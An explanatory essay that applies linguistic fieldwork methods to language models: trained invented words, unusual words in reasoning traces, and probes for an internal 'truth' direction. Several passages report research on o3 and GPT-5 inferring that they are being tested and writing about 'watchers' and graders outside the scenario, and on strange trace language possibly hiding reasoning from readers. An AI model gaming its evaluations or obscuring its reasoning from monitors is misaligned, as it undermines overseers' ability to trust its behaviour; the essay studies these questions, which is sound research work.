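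The second test makes two phrases share a word. "She ran a marathon and a bakery" sounds like a pun, because "ran" has to mean two things at once. "She ate soup and an apple" doesn't, although people eat soup and apples differently, so "ate" has one meaning that covers both. If "the leaf and the sky are grue" sounds ordinary, that suggests "grue" has one general meaning. Sentences with "so did" work similarly. "They saw her duck, and so did I" can't mean that they saw her bird and I saw her crouch.

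Arnold Zwicky and Jerrold Sadock described how such tests go wrong in *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (1975). Their most important warning concerns words where one meaning includes the other. "Dog" can mean any dog or only a male one, but "Rex is a dog, and so is Bella" is fine even if Bella is female, because the broad meaning covers both animals. So the test doesn't detect the ambiguity. It wouldn't have worked for *o'qa* either, since whatever somebody should do is also something they can do. The contradiction test works better for "dog", because a breeder can say "Bella isn't a dog, she's a bitch" without denying what species she is.

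The contradiction test can fail because people are good at making sense of contradictions. Someone who says that a tiny electric vehicle "is a car but it isn't a car" probably means that it is an unusual car. The pun test can also miss a difference in meaning. "Lunch was delicious and took two hours" sounds fine, even though the food was delicious and the event took two hours.

The colour and spatial studies collected labels, so they can't show how many meanings a model's word has, though the tests for this are easy to run on a model. For the pun test, an investigator could take the model's naturalness score for "She ran a marathon and a bakery", subtract its score for "She ran a marathon and she ran a bakery", and do the same for "ate". Repeating the verb removes the pun but keeps the odd pairing of marathons with bakeries, so the subtraction isolates the effect of sharing the verb. As with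 the stories about "know", the sentences should be new, not textbook examples.

For "harmful", the investigator could describe a company that forbids its chatbot to discuss recipes, and a user who asks it for a cake recipe. The model then judges "That request is harmful, but it isn't harmful". If "harmful" has two meanings for the model, "dangerous" and "forbidden", the sentence can be true. If it has one general meaning, "dangerous or forbidden", the model should reject the sentence and call the request harmful. The investigator would also need an ordinary contradiction, such as "That request is short, but it isn't short", to find out how often the model explains contradictions away. (A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, raises a similar question, because two features may belong to one concept.)

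### Crisp judgments

For words that apply by degree, like "tall", linguists can also test whether speakers accept a comparison between two things that are almost the same. In *Vague predicates, crisp judgments*, Deal and Hohaus tested this in Nez Perce by describing one woman who was 5 feet 8 inches tall and another who was a quarter of an inch shorter. Speakers fully accepted the Nez Perce for "Drea is taller than me", which is a crisp judgment because even a tiny difference is enough.

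In Washo, a language of the western United States, the nearest equivalent of "This ladder is taller than that one" is "This ladder is tall, that one is not tall". The linguist Ryan Bochnak found that speakers don't consider this sentence appropriate when the ladders are nearly the same height, and add a hedge like "almost". The sentence needs a standard of tallness that falls between the two heights, and such a small difference hardly justifies setting one there.

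Deal and Hohaus show that the Nez Perce word for "tall" need not refer to a scale of heights. On an analysis by the linguist Ewan Klein, "A is taller than B" means only that there is some context in which A counts as tall and B doesn't. Any difference in height is enough for that, and the definition doesn't involve measuring it. "Exactly 7 centimetres taller" does require measurement, and Nez Perce has no way to say it. This fits Klein's analysis, but the language might instead have a scale and lack a place in the sentence for the amount. Deal and Hohaus prefer Klein's analysis because it also accounts for how Nez Perce speakers ask about and state measurements.

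An investigator could use the same test to find out whether a model's "harmful" is a matter of degree or only sorts requests into harmful and harmless. If it only sorts, the model should have a clear preference about which of two requests is more harmful when they fall on opposite sides of the boundary, and its preference should be close to 50% when both fall on the same side. If harm is a matter of degree for the model, it should still have a preference between two requests on the same side, even when they differ only slightly. Jaipersaud and Creager found that one scale fits 98% of a model's comparisons of severity, which suggests that "severe", at least, is a matter of degree.

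The smallest differences are hard to test fairly. If one request would delay an ambulance by 30 minutes and the other by 31, the model can answer correctly by picking the larger number. So in half the pairs, the smaller number should belong to the more harmful request, for example when the requests differ in how many minutes of warning people get before a power cut. To check for a scale that supports measurement, the investigator could ask how many times more harmful one request is than another. If the model rates A as twice as harmful as B and B as three times as harmful as C, it should rate A as six times as harmful as C.

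## Words that acquire new meanings in a model

A model can repeat a dictionary's definition of "know", so its definition may not describe how it uses the word. Words that aren't in any dictionary avoid this problem. Researchers have trained invented words into models, and at least one model started using ordinary words in unusual ways during its training. In both cases an investigator has to work out the meaning from how the model uses the word, as a fieldworker would.

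### Training a new word

A model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents that token. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, by training only the new words' embeddings. They added a token for each new word and started it off with the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single". The rest of the model stayed frozen, so it handled all other words exactly as before.

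One of the words, here called *blick*, was meant to produce one-sentence answers. The researchers took 700 ordinary questions, added "Give me a *blick* answer" to each, and made 2,100 training examples. Each example paired a one-sentence answer with the kind of long answer the model normally gives, and none defined the word.

Let *r*(*y*) be the log probability of an answer *y* under the current embedding, minus its log probability before training. Training then minimises

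−log σ(β[*r*(short) − *r*(long)]) − log σ(β*r*(short)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. The first term falls as the short answer gains on the long one. The second falls as the short answer becomes more probable than it was at the start, which prevents the model from succeeding just by making long answers less likely.

### Asking the model what the word means

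Hewitt and colleagues trained seven words like this and asked the model what each one meant, a method they call self-verbalization. They asked it for synonyms and put twelve open questions to it, such as what *blick* responses are like. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the twelve answers into a single instruction.

To check whether the model was making up its answers, the researchers used what they call plug-in evaluation. They took the request "Give me a *blick* answer", replaced the new word with the model's synonym or description, and measured whether the model still behaved the same way. The score is the share of the gap between the model's ordinary behaviour and the training examples that the replacement closes. Gemma's answers ordinarily averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged 1.9 sentences, which closes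 41.0/41.7, or 98%, of the gap.

| What the word should produce | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Average of all seven words | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

On average, the descriptions did nearly as well as the words themselves. The worst case was the word for frequent use of "like". The word raised "like" from 0.3% to 9.3% of the model's words, but the model's description of it raised the share to only 3.1%. The synonyms the model gave for it, "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", are unrelated to saying "like" often.

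The synonyms fit "single", the word whose embedding the researchers started from. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. So the synonyms may partly describe the starting point rather than what the word acquired in training. Researchers could easily check this by training the same word again from several starting points and keeping only the synonyms that come up each time.

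The long descriptions have a different problem, which is that each of the twelve questions also included the request "Give me a *blick* answer", so the model often showed the behaviour while describing it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for "like", Gemini noticed how often the word appeared in the answers instead of relying on their content. Something similar may have happened with the word for flattery. When the researchers asked what such responses are, the model called them "almost robotic" once and playful twice, and didn't mention praise. But its answers about tone did mention admiration, and most of its replies were full of compliments. Gemini's summary included an instruction to open with a warm compliment, and it closed 100% of the gap.

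Plug-in evaluation shows that a model's description of a word works, but not that the model had inside knowledge of the word. As with definitions, testing for inside knowledge requires comparing the self-description with an outsider's, such as an instruction that another model writes from the training examples alone.

The 127% for wrong answers is a reason to be cautious about the score. The training examples were answers with a factual error or some other fatal flaw, such as "Lyon" for the capital of France. The description calls for a random word or a string of characters, perhaps with misspellings, so "banana" would fit it. A judge scoring how wrong an answer is would give high marks to both, even though they are wrong in different ways.

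### "Lack"

In an early experiment, the researchers prompted Gemma for ten synonyms of the one-sentence word. Its output gave the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", with synonyms that included "no", "lack", "absence" and "void". Hewitt writes in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that the team first considered "lack" a negative result because they had hoped for something like "concise".

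Hewitt and colleagues then tried the prompt "Give me a lack answer", which cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65% of the gap. A request for a tiramisu recipe got little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Gemini 2.5 Flash had never been trained on the new word, but "lack" cut its median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt adds that Gemma's answers lack the same terse tone when it is explicitly asked for a single sentence, so "lack" describes the new word better in that respect than "single-sentence" does. Hewitt and colleagues call words like this machine-only synonyms.

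The request itself might shorten answers whatever word goes into it. Other results are mixed. "Give me a record answer" left the average at 42.8 sentences, so the request alone doesn't shorten answers. But "identical", which nobody would take to mean "short", cut the average length from 787 words to 381.

"Lack" might also have its ordinary meaning. A person who received this odd request might guess that the answer should have something missing, and write very little. The researchers report no test with people, so their claim that the word signals brevity only to machines rests on intuition. The agreement between the two models adds little support for the claim, because Google made both.

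### When equal effects hide different meanings

Plug-in evaluation resembles a translation task, so its results may depend on the sentence used. Deal's consultants accepted both "can" and "should" as translations until she changed the rest of the sentence. Similarly, "lack" and *blick* both shorten answers after "Give me a", but they may have different effects in other sentences.

Hewitt and colleagues tested five of their seven trained words in other frames. The words closed 101% of the gap in the frame they were trained in, 75% in other phrasings of the request, and 52% when the request combined two of the new words. Training on ten phrasings and six negated ones, instead of a single phrasing, raised the figures to 96% for other phrasings and 76% for pairs.

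The score for negated requests, such as "Give me a not *blick* answer", is harder to interpret. It is 100% minus the share of the gap closed, so a word with no effect would get a perfect score. The words trained on one phrasing scored 76%, so the answers still moved about a quarter of the way towards what the request ruled out.

These tests cover only the trained words, not the synonyms or descriptions. To find out whether "lack" and *blick* mean the same thing, an investigator could start with three candidate meanings and ask the model which of two answers is more *blick*, then which is more "lack".

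| The two answers | "One sentence long" | "Terse" | "With something missing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 60-word sentence, or three sentences of three words each, both complete | the 60-word sentence | the three short sentences | no preference |
| A complete recipe in one short sentence, or a page-long recipe that leaves out the eggs | the short recipe | the short recipe | the long recipe |

If the model picked the 60-word sentence as more *blick* and the recipe without eggs as more "lack", the two words would differ in meaning even though they affect requests similarly. The order of the answers should vary, in case the model favours whichever comes first.

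The model might also fail this test for both words. It learned *blick* only from requests, and a word that affects what a model writes may not help it judge what somebody else has written. The investigator could then stay with requests and ask for "a *blick* answer in exactly five sentences". If *blick* means "terse", the model should write five very short sentences. If it means "with something missing", the five sentences can be any length but should leave something out. If it means "one sentence long", the request contradicts itself, and the model would have to ignore part of it. If *blick* turned out to work in only a few kinds of request, it would be more like a trigger for certain behavior than a word with a meaning.

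In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained a new word, "~kidmode", into Mistral 7B using answers simple enough for schoolchildren, and found some signs that it behaved like a word. In their example, an explanation of how computers process language, the "not ~kidmode" answer was more technical than the "~kidmode" one, and the "anti-~kidmode" answer was more technical still. English speakers would probably expect that order, but "not ~kidmode" may simply have produced the model's usual style.

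Their other word, "~short", cut the average answer from 303 words to 53. The model listed "brief" and "succinct" as synonyms, but also "momentary" and "fleeting". The training concerned only the length of texts, so the model may have connected the new word to English "short", which also applies to time. The prompt "Tell me a story about a ~short visit" would distinguish the two meanings. If the word means "short", the visit should be over quickly, and if it means "in few words", the story should be brief but the visit could last a month. When Park and colleagues asked for both words at once, "~short" still closed 84.5% of its gap, but "~kidmode" fell from 69% to 23%.

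Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word whose meaning they couldn't state in ordinary terms. They trained it on answers to which a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer, together with two other words, one for short answers and one for answers with many numbers. Requests using the Gemini word got an answer of the right kind 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the model had only seen a few examples in its prompt. But 63% of these answers were also short, so the word might have just meant "short".

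The word for many numbers makes answers longer, so it helps to test whether the Gemini word only shortens them. When the word for many numbers was used alone, 5% of answers were short, and Gemini assigned a higher probability to 10%. When the Gemini word was added, 4% were short, and Gemini assigned a higher probability to 24%. So the Gemini word does something besides shortening answers, but it is still unclear how to describe that effect in terms a person could apply.

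### Ordinary words in reasoning traces

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train them to do this partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it does not require the words in the reasoning to keep their usual meanings.

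In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI looked at how some words changed during the training of the company's o3 model. They gave the same five test scenarios to versions of the model saved at several points in one stretch of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one scenario the model keeps a log of measurements, and in another it plays a repeated game for points.

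The researchers classified each use of "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" by whether it referred to something in the scenario's story or something outside it, such as whatever was grading the exercise. In the game scenario, for instance, "scoreboard" could mean the players' points or the model's own score for the exercise. The model rarely used these words early in training. Later it used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the story.

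Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read a lot of traces to find these words. Researchers had detected strange vocabulary by comparing how often each word appears in the traces and in ordinary web text. This method easily finds words like "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which o3 sometimes repeats many times in a row. "Scoreboard" is much harder to catch because each sentence containing it looks like normal English. It is like a false friend, such as Spanish *éxito*, which looks like "exit" but means "success".

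They conclude that the meanings of the words changed in training, but a word can come to refer to different things without changing its meaning. When someone changes jobs, "my boss" refers to a different person, but "boss" still means the same thing. Similarly, "watchers" may have meant "whoever is watching" throughout training, while the model came to write more about watchers outside the story. An investigator could test this by giving a late version of the model a scenario in which a guard watches a room on camera. The model should accept "watcher" as a word for the guard if it still means "whoever is watching", but should choose another word if it now means only those who check the model's work.

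The change of topic is a less natural explanation for "Redwood". The evaluation group METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was in a test but attributed the test to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. In their five scenarios, "Redwood" appeared even more often than "OpenAI". Its uses varied but generally related to deception, evaluation or alignment.

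### Meaning or residue

Strange words in a model's reasoning traces may also be leftovers of training that mean nothing. Training makes every word in a successful attempt a little more likely, including words that contributed nothing. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and then always wears them. The forum post gives six explanations for strange words, and all six could be true, each of different words.

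| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The words form a better language for the task | Removing them harms performance a lot |
| They are residue that accompanied success | Removing them makes little or no difference |
| They break up a repetitive line of thought | They come in long runs, and removing them does some harm |
| They hide the reasoning from readers | They are more common where a person is likely to check |
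| The language drifts at random | Penalising strange language costs nothing in performance |
| Two learned habits conflict | They appear mostly on unusual questions |

1a3orn uses "watchers" to illustrate how a new language might begin, and strings like "illusions marinade" to illustrate residue. The word "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's traces on science questions as in ordinary text, and 6,943 times as frequent in its traces on alignment tests. 1a3orn treats the word's high frequency in both settings as evidence against hiding. That frequency also makes it harder to argue that "marinade" has a meaning related to either subject.

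Removing a word tests whether it is useful, not whether it means anything. People can delete "as I said before" from an argument without weakening it, but the phrase still has a meaning. A meaningless string could help a model just by giving it more steps of computation before it answers.

The evidence from removing passages is also weaker than it once seemed. A 2025 paper by Jozdien reported that several models wrote unreadable passages in their traces and did worse without them. One was DeepSeek's R1, which various online providers offer. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, by nostalgebraist, repeated the R1 experiment with a different provider. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no trace was close to gibberish. On the questions where the original traces had been least readable, R1 answered 78% incorrectly in the original run and 48% in the new one.

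So the gibberish probably came from a badly configured copy of R1 rather than from the model's own language, much as a faulty recorder might lead a linguist to transcribe sounds that nobody made. Jozdien accepted that this had contaminated the results and that the paper's evidence didn't support some of its claims. He still thinks models get some use out of illegible reasoning. He also thinks the results for a Qwen model may be less affected, though he isn't confident of that.

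None of this counts against the findings on "watchers" and "Redwood", which came from OpenAI's own models and aren't gibberish. Much of the dispute conflates the two kinds of word. There is good reason to doubt that "illusions marinade" means anything, but much less reason to doubt that "watchers" does. One reader of 1a3orn's post thought "watchers" was ordinary religious language, and another thought it meant that somebody might be reading.

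Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a mathematical argument that reinforcement learning lets a model's language drift without limit. They measure drift as

E[*D*(human ‖ model)],

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows when the model gives a very low probability to things people would write, and E averages it over prompts. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can change its reasoning text in any way that leaves its answers the same, so the drift has no upper limit. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of written examples does impose a limit.

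Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. But drift can grow without any word changing its meaning. Suppose people answer a question correctly half the time, and a model reasons in the same plain English as they do but answers correctly 99.9% of the time. The difference in answers alone gives a drift of about 2.8, which rises to about 6.2 if the model is correct 99.9999% of the time. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model kept human reasoning on problems people get wrong but reached correct answers, it would have to be interpreting that reasoning differently. That is plausible when the reasoning clearly leads to a wrong answer, but less so when it is merely incomplete.

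Their experiments bear more directly on real models. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, with five runs of reinforcement learning and five of imitation for each. Other models tried to guess each answer from part of the trace, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow, even when they matched the runs for accuracy. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, there was almost no difference between the two methods.

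The separate Llama and Gemma runs were also worse at following each other's traces than the imitation runs were, which suggests that each run had changed in a different way. But a trace can be hard to follow because it skips steps, so this doesn't establish that any word's meaning had changed.

Sullivan and Koller give one example of a shift in reference. In a problem about the cost of grooming a dog, a trained Llama model wrote about the cost of the dog. It may have been using "dog" to mean the grooming, abbreviating as a groomer might in saying "the dog is forty dollars", or making a mistake. A new problem that gives both the price of a dog and the price of grooming it would help narrow down the explanation. If the model then used "the cost of the dog" for the purchase price, it had probably been abbreviating or had made a mistake. If it still used the phrase for the grooming, the new meaning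 would look more stable.

Users also see odd vocabulary in what models write. Sullivan and Koller mention tools that translate "Claudish", the style of Anthropic's Claude models, into plain English. In their example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes "Only owners can merge". The original is dense, but its use of "land" is closer to jargon than to a new meaning, because programmers already use the word for merging a change.

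### Two readings of "Redwood"

"Redwood" could refer to the organisation of that name, which the model often wrongly believes is behind its tests. Or it could have become a general word for a safety test, as "hoover" became a word for any vacuum cleaner. Traces from safety tests hardly distinguish these readings, because we would expect the word to appear there in either case. The following contexts would distinguish them.

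| Context | Name of the organisation | "Safety test" |
|---|---|---|
| A safety test that another organisation wrote | no | yes |
| Redwood Research's advertisement for an accountant | yes | no |
| A safety test that Redwood Research wrote | yes | yes |
| A school spelling test | no | no |

The first two contexts are contrastive, and the other two check reliability, as in the test of "know".

The investigator can write the beginning of a trace, such as "This looks like something from", and measure how probable "Redwood" is as the next word. This is better than asking the model in conversation, where it may use "Redwood" normally even if it uses the word differently in its traces. As a control, the investigator can measure the probability of another organisation's name that none of the contexts mention.

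A model might also disbelieve a document that names another author, and still think that Redwood Research wrote the test. The beginning of the trace should therefore rule this out: "Redwood Research had nothing to do with this test. It's still a typical". If "Redwood" is a name, it should be much less likely as the next word here than after a sentence that doesn't specify who wrote the test. If it means "safety test", it should remain a natural continuation. Mentioning "Redwood" makes it more likely to come up again, so the investigator would need to compare the result with that for a name like "Apollo", from another organisation that writes such tests.

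Another check is plug-in evaluation, in which the investigator takes real traces, replaces "Redwood" with "Redwood Research, the organisation" in one copy and "a safety test" in another, and lets the model continue from each. The better reading is the one whose continuations differ less from those of the original trace, allowing for any awkward grammar the replacement causes. If deleting the word or swapping in an unrelated one also made no difference, and the word was equally likely in all four contexts, that would favour residue.

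OpenAI doesn't publish o3's full traces, so only its own staff could run most of these tests on that model. The results might not carry over to other models. If separate training runs drift in different directions, as Sullivan and Koller's small models seem to have done, "Redwood" could be a name in one model and a general word in another.

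## What an internal "truth" direction represents

"Redwood" appears in text that people can read, but a direction in a model's activations has no word attached until a researcher supplies one. Several groups have found directions that separate true statements from false ones and call them truth directions. That label is a translation, and it can be wrong in the same way a linguist's can. "Should" fitted *o'qa* in every sentence Deal had tried until she added a negation. Similarly, "true" may fit a direction only in the statements that researchers have tried so far.

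### How researchers find the direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) calculated a truth direction for Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They wrote lists of short statements, half true and half false but otherwise as alike as possible, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They ran each statement through the model and recorded the activations at the final full stop, where the model has processed the whole statement. The truth direction is the average activation for the true statements minus the average for the false ones, as with the "harmfulness direction" for prompts.

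Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and they averaged (3, 2) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The truth direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 1). To score a new statement with activations (2.5, 1.5), we subtract the overall average, (2, 1.5), which leaves (0.5, 0). We then multiply each number by the matching number in the direction and add the results, which gives a score *s* of 1. The function 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) converts this score into a probability of about 73% that the statement is true. For a real model, the same calculation uses thousands of numbers.

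The more common method, logistic regression, adjusts the numbers in the direction until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The two methods can give different directions. If some other property, such as the topic, also shifts the activations partly along the truth direction, regression reduces the interference by using a different direction, which may still classify well. Marks and Tegmark found that the two methods were about equally accurate on new kinds of statement in the larger LLaMA-2 models.

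A model trained only to predict text might have a "truth" direction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on data with this pattern. The model first memorised individual facts and only later developed a direction that separated true from false, which improved its predictions. This explains why a direction for truth would be useful, but the same explanation applies to a direction for "the kind of thing that reliable texts contain".

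### Five candidate meanings

A truth direction might represent whether a statement is true, whether it is probable as text, whether people widely believe it, whether a character in the prompt believes it, or whether a human judge would accept it. Nearly all true statements in a list of capital cities have all five properties. The table gives contexts where the properties differ. Alice is a character in the prompt who is well informed except where noted.

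| Statement | True | Probable as text | Widely believed | Alice believes it | A judge accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "The city of Paris is not in France" | no | yes | no | no | no |
| A popular myth in unusual wording | no | no | yes | no | no |
| "Chile is in Africa", after a story in which Alice thinks all of South America is in Africa | no | no | no | yes | no |
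| "This program has no bugs", about a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer who checks it | no | no | no | no | yes |

In each of the last four rows, a different candidate is the only one that predicts a yes. Those four contexts are therefore enough to distinguish all five candidates, as long as the investigator words the last three statements so that they are unlikely as text. Researchers have tested the second row thoroughly, the third and fourth partly, and the fifth hardly at all.

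### True or probable

Marks and Tegmark measured how closely truth correlated with probability in LLaMA-2-70B. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about what Spanish words mean, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. For example, the false statement "The city of Paris is not in France" counts as probable because the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". A direction found using only affirmative statements might therefore represent either truth or probability, and negated statements distinguish the two.

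Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier team's probes on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model and found that they failed on negated statements. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts but 37% to 41% accurate on negations of such facts, which is worse than guessing. When the original affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies were added to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%, so "true" was a bad translation of whatever the probes had found.

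Marks and Tegmark got much better results with simpler statements. They trained a probe on statements about cities and their negations, then tested it on negated statements about Spanish words. It was 96% accurate in the 13-billion-parameter model and 99% in the 70-billion one. True statements in that test tend to be less probable than false ones, so a probe for probable text would have done badly. They also trained probes on text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word, and these did worse than chance where truth and probability conflicted.

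A probe could also succeed by picking up patterns in the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this by training classifiers on only the words of each statement. On the negated Spanish statements, such a classifier scored 50%, so wording doesn't explain the 96% and 99%.

Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on statements like "Sixty-one is larger than fifty" and tested it on statements with "smaller". A classifier that saw only the words got every test statement wrong, presumably because it had learned that a bigger number in first place means "true". The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model was right 7% of the time, so "the bigger number comes first" would be a better translation of its direction than "true". On the 70-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe scored 55%, which fits neither translation well.

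Training on both "larger" and "smaller" fixed this, and the resulting probes were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish words in both models. Their accuracy also counts against another possible meaning that Marks and Tegmark considered, "these two things are closely associated", as Beijing and China are, because a probe can learn little about such associations from number comparisons.

### True or widely believed

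Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would have fitted their labels as well as truth did, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by person X". Researchers can rule some of these out with better statements, but they need statements whose truth they can be sure of, and those are mostly statements that people agree on. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

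Popular myths that experts reject would separate truth from common belief. They wouldn't separate truth from expert belief, because the experts supply the labels.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares falsehoods that people of a particular era believed with falsehoods they would have rejected. A probe that separates the two kinds points almost at a right angle to the truth direction, so the model seems to represent "people believed this then" separately from "this is true". But both kinds are false, so the comparison doesn't show where a myth that most people believe today falls along the truth direction. The paper also warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

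### How far the direction generalises

If "true" is the right translation, the same direction should separate true statements from false ones on any topic. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi tested this in four small Llama and Gemma models in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), with the most detail on Llama 3.1 8B. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gives 0.

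A probe trained on simple statements about cities classified new ones almost perfectly from layer 4 of 32 onwards. On negated statements, the same probe scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10 but did well in the middle layers. In the early layers it was detecting something like "this city goes with this country", so its output didn't flip when "not" was added, as it should have if the probe were detecting truth. An investigator who looked only at layer 7 would therefore have recorded a different meaning from one who looked only at layer 20.

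This probably doesn't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed, since the two researchers used the last layers of their model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares models of increasing ability and proposes that the result depends more on the model than on the kind of probe. Poulis and colleagues summarise its findings as strong generalisation across simple logical changes to a statement and weaker generalisation to difficult sets of questions.

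Poulis and colleagues then made the statements harder without changing the subject. One example is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. So the activations contain information about which of the longer statements are true, but mostly along a different direction from the one the two-city probe found.

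This has at least two possible interpretations. The shared direction may mean something narrower than "true", such as "matches a fact I can look up". Or it may mean "true", but the model hasn't finished counting by the full stop. A consultant who hasn't added up a column of figures can't say whether the total is right, but a linguist learns nothing from that about the consultant's word for "true". To tell which interpretation is right, an investigator could ask the model each question directly and keep only those it answers correctly without writing out any steps. Poulis and colleagues didn't examine the models' answers. They acknowledge that any of their probes may have found a property that only goes along with truth in one task, and the 0.82 could be an example of this.

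Putting "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements also produced a direction almost at a right angle to the old one. But the directions for differently worded questions were very similar, and they generalised better. A probe trained on sums with two operations did poorly on facts about cities when no question was added, but scored 0.96 when one was. A question makes the model prepare an answer, so these directions might represent "the answer is yes" as much as "the statement is true". Asking "Is the following incorrect?" would separate the two.

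Changing only the format seems to matter less. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a probe trained on plain text worked nearly as well on the same kind of statement in a chat format, and only the baseline of its scores shifted.

A probe with two labels also has to classify every statement as true or false, even when the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore propose a probe with more than two classes. Field linguists have the same reason to let consultants give answers other than yes or no.

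### Searching for truth without labels

All these probes learn from labels people supplied, so they can't easily separate what is true from what people think is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They reasoned that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few properties other than truth have this logical structure.

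Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a list of yes-or-no questions and answers each one both ways. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair. To keep the search from simply finding the last word, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". A probe then gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

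[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to everything, but the second term would then be 0.25. Both terms are zero only if the probe assigns a probability of 1 to one version and 0 to the other, and the formula doesn't depend on which version is correct.

Across ten collections of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias. These figures leave out one of the six models, which had already trained on most of the collections. Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result suggested that the probe had found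 something other than what the model was about to say.

### Why the formula doesn't pick out truth

But many other properties satisfy the formula perfectly. One example uses two questions, which make four statements, to compare a probe for truth with a probe for whether the question is about animals.

| Statement | Probe for truth | Probe for animals |
|---|---|---|
| "Is Paris in France? Yes" | 1 | 0 |
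| "Is Paris in France? No" | 0 | 1 |
| "Are whales mammals? Yes" | 1 | 1 |
| "Are whales mammals? No" | 0 | 0 |

The animal probe answers "yes" to any question about animals and "no" to any other, so it denies that Paris is in France. But its two probabilities for each question add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so its loss is zero, the same as the truth probe's. (A probe for statements that end in "Yes" would match the truth column here. That is the probe that subtracting the averages is meant to prevent.)

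Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for every way of dividing the questions into two groups, some probe achieves the best possible loss. Let *h* be any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss becomes [*h* − *h*]², which is zero. The second term is also zero because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero.

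The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a simple linear probe can always express it. Truth might still be the easiest feature to find, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments on several models, including DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Their prompts asked whether a film review was positive or negative. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt before making the contrast pairs' activations. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many probes instead separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts with 100% accuracy. Probes that differed only in their random starting values sometimes found different features.

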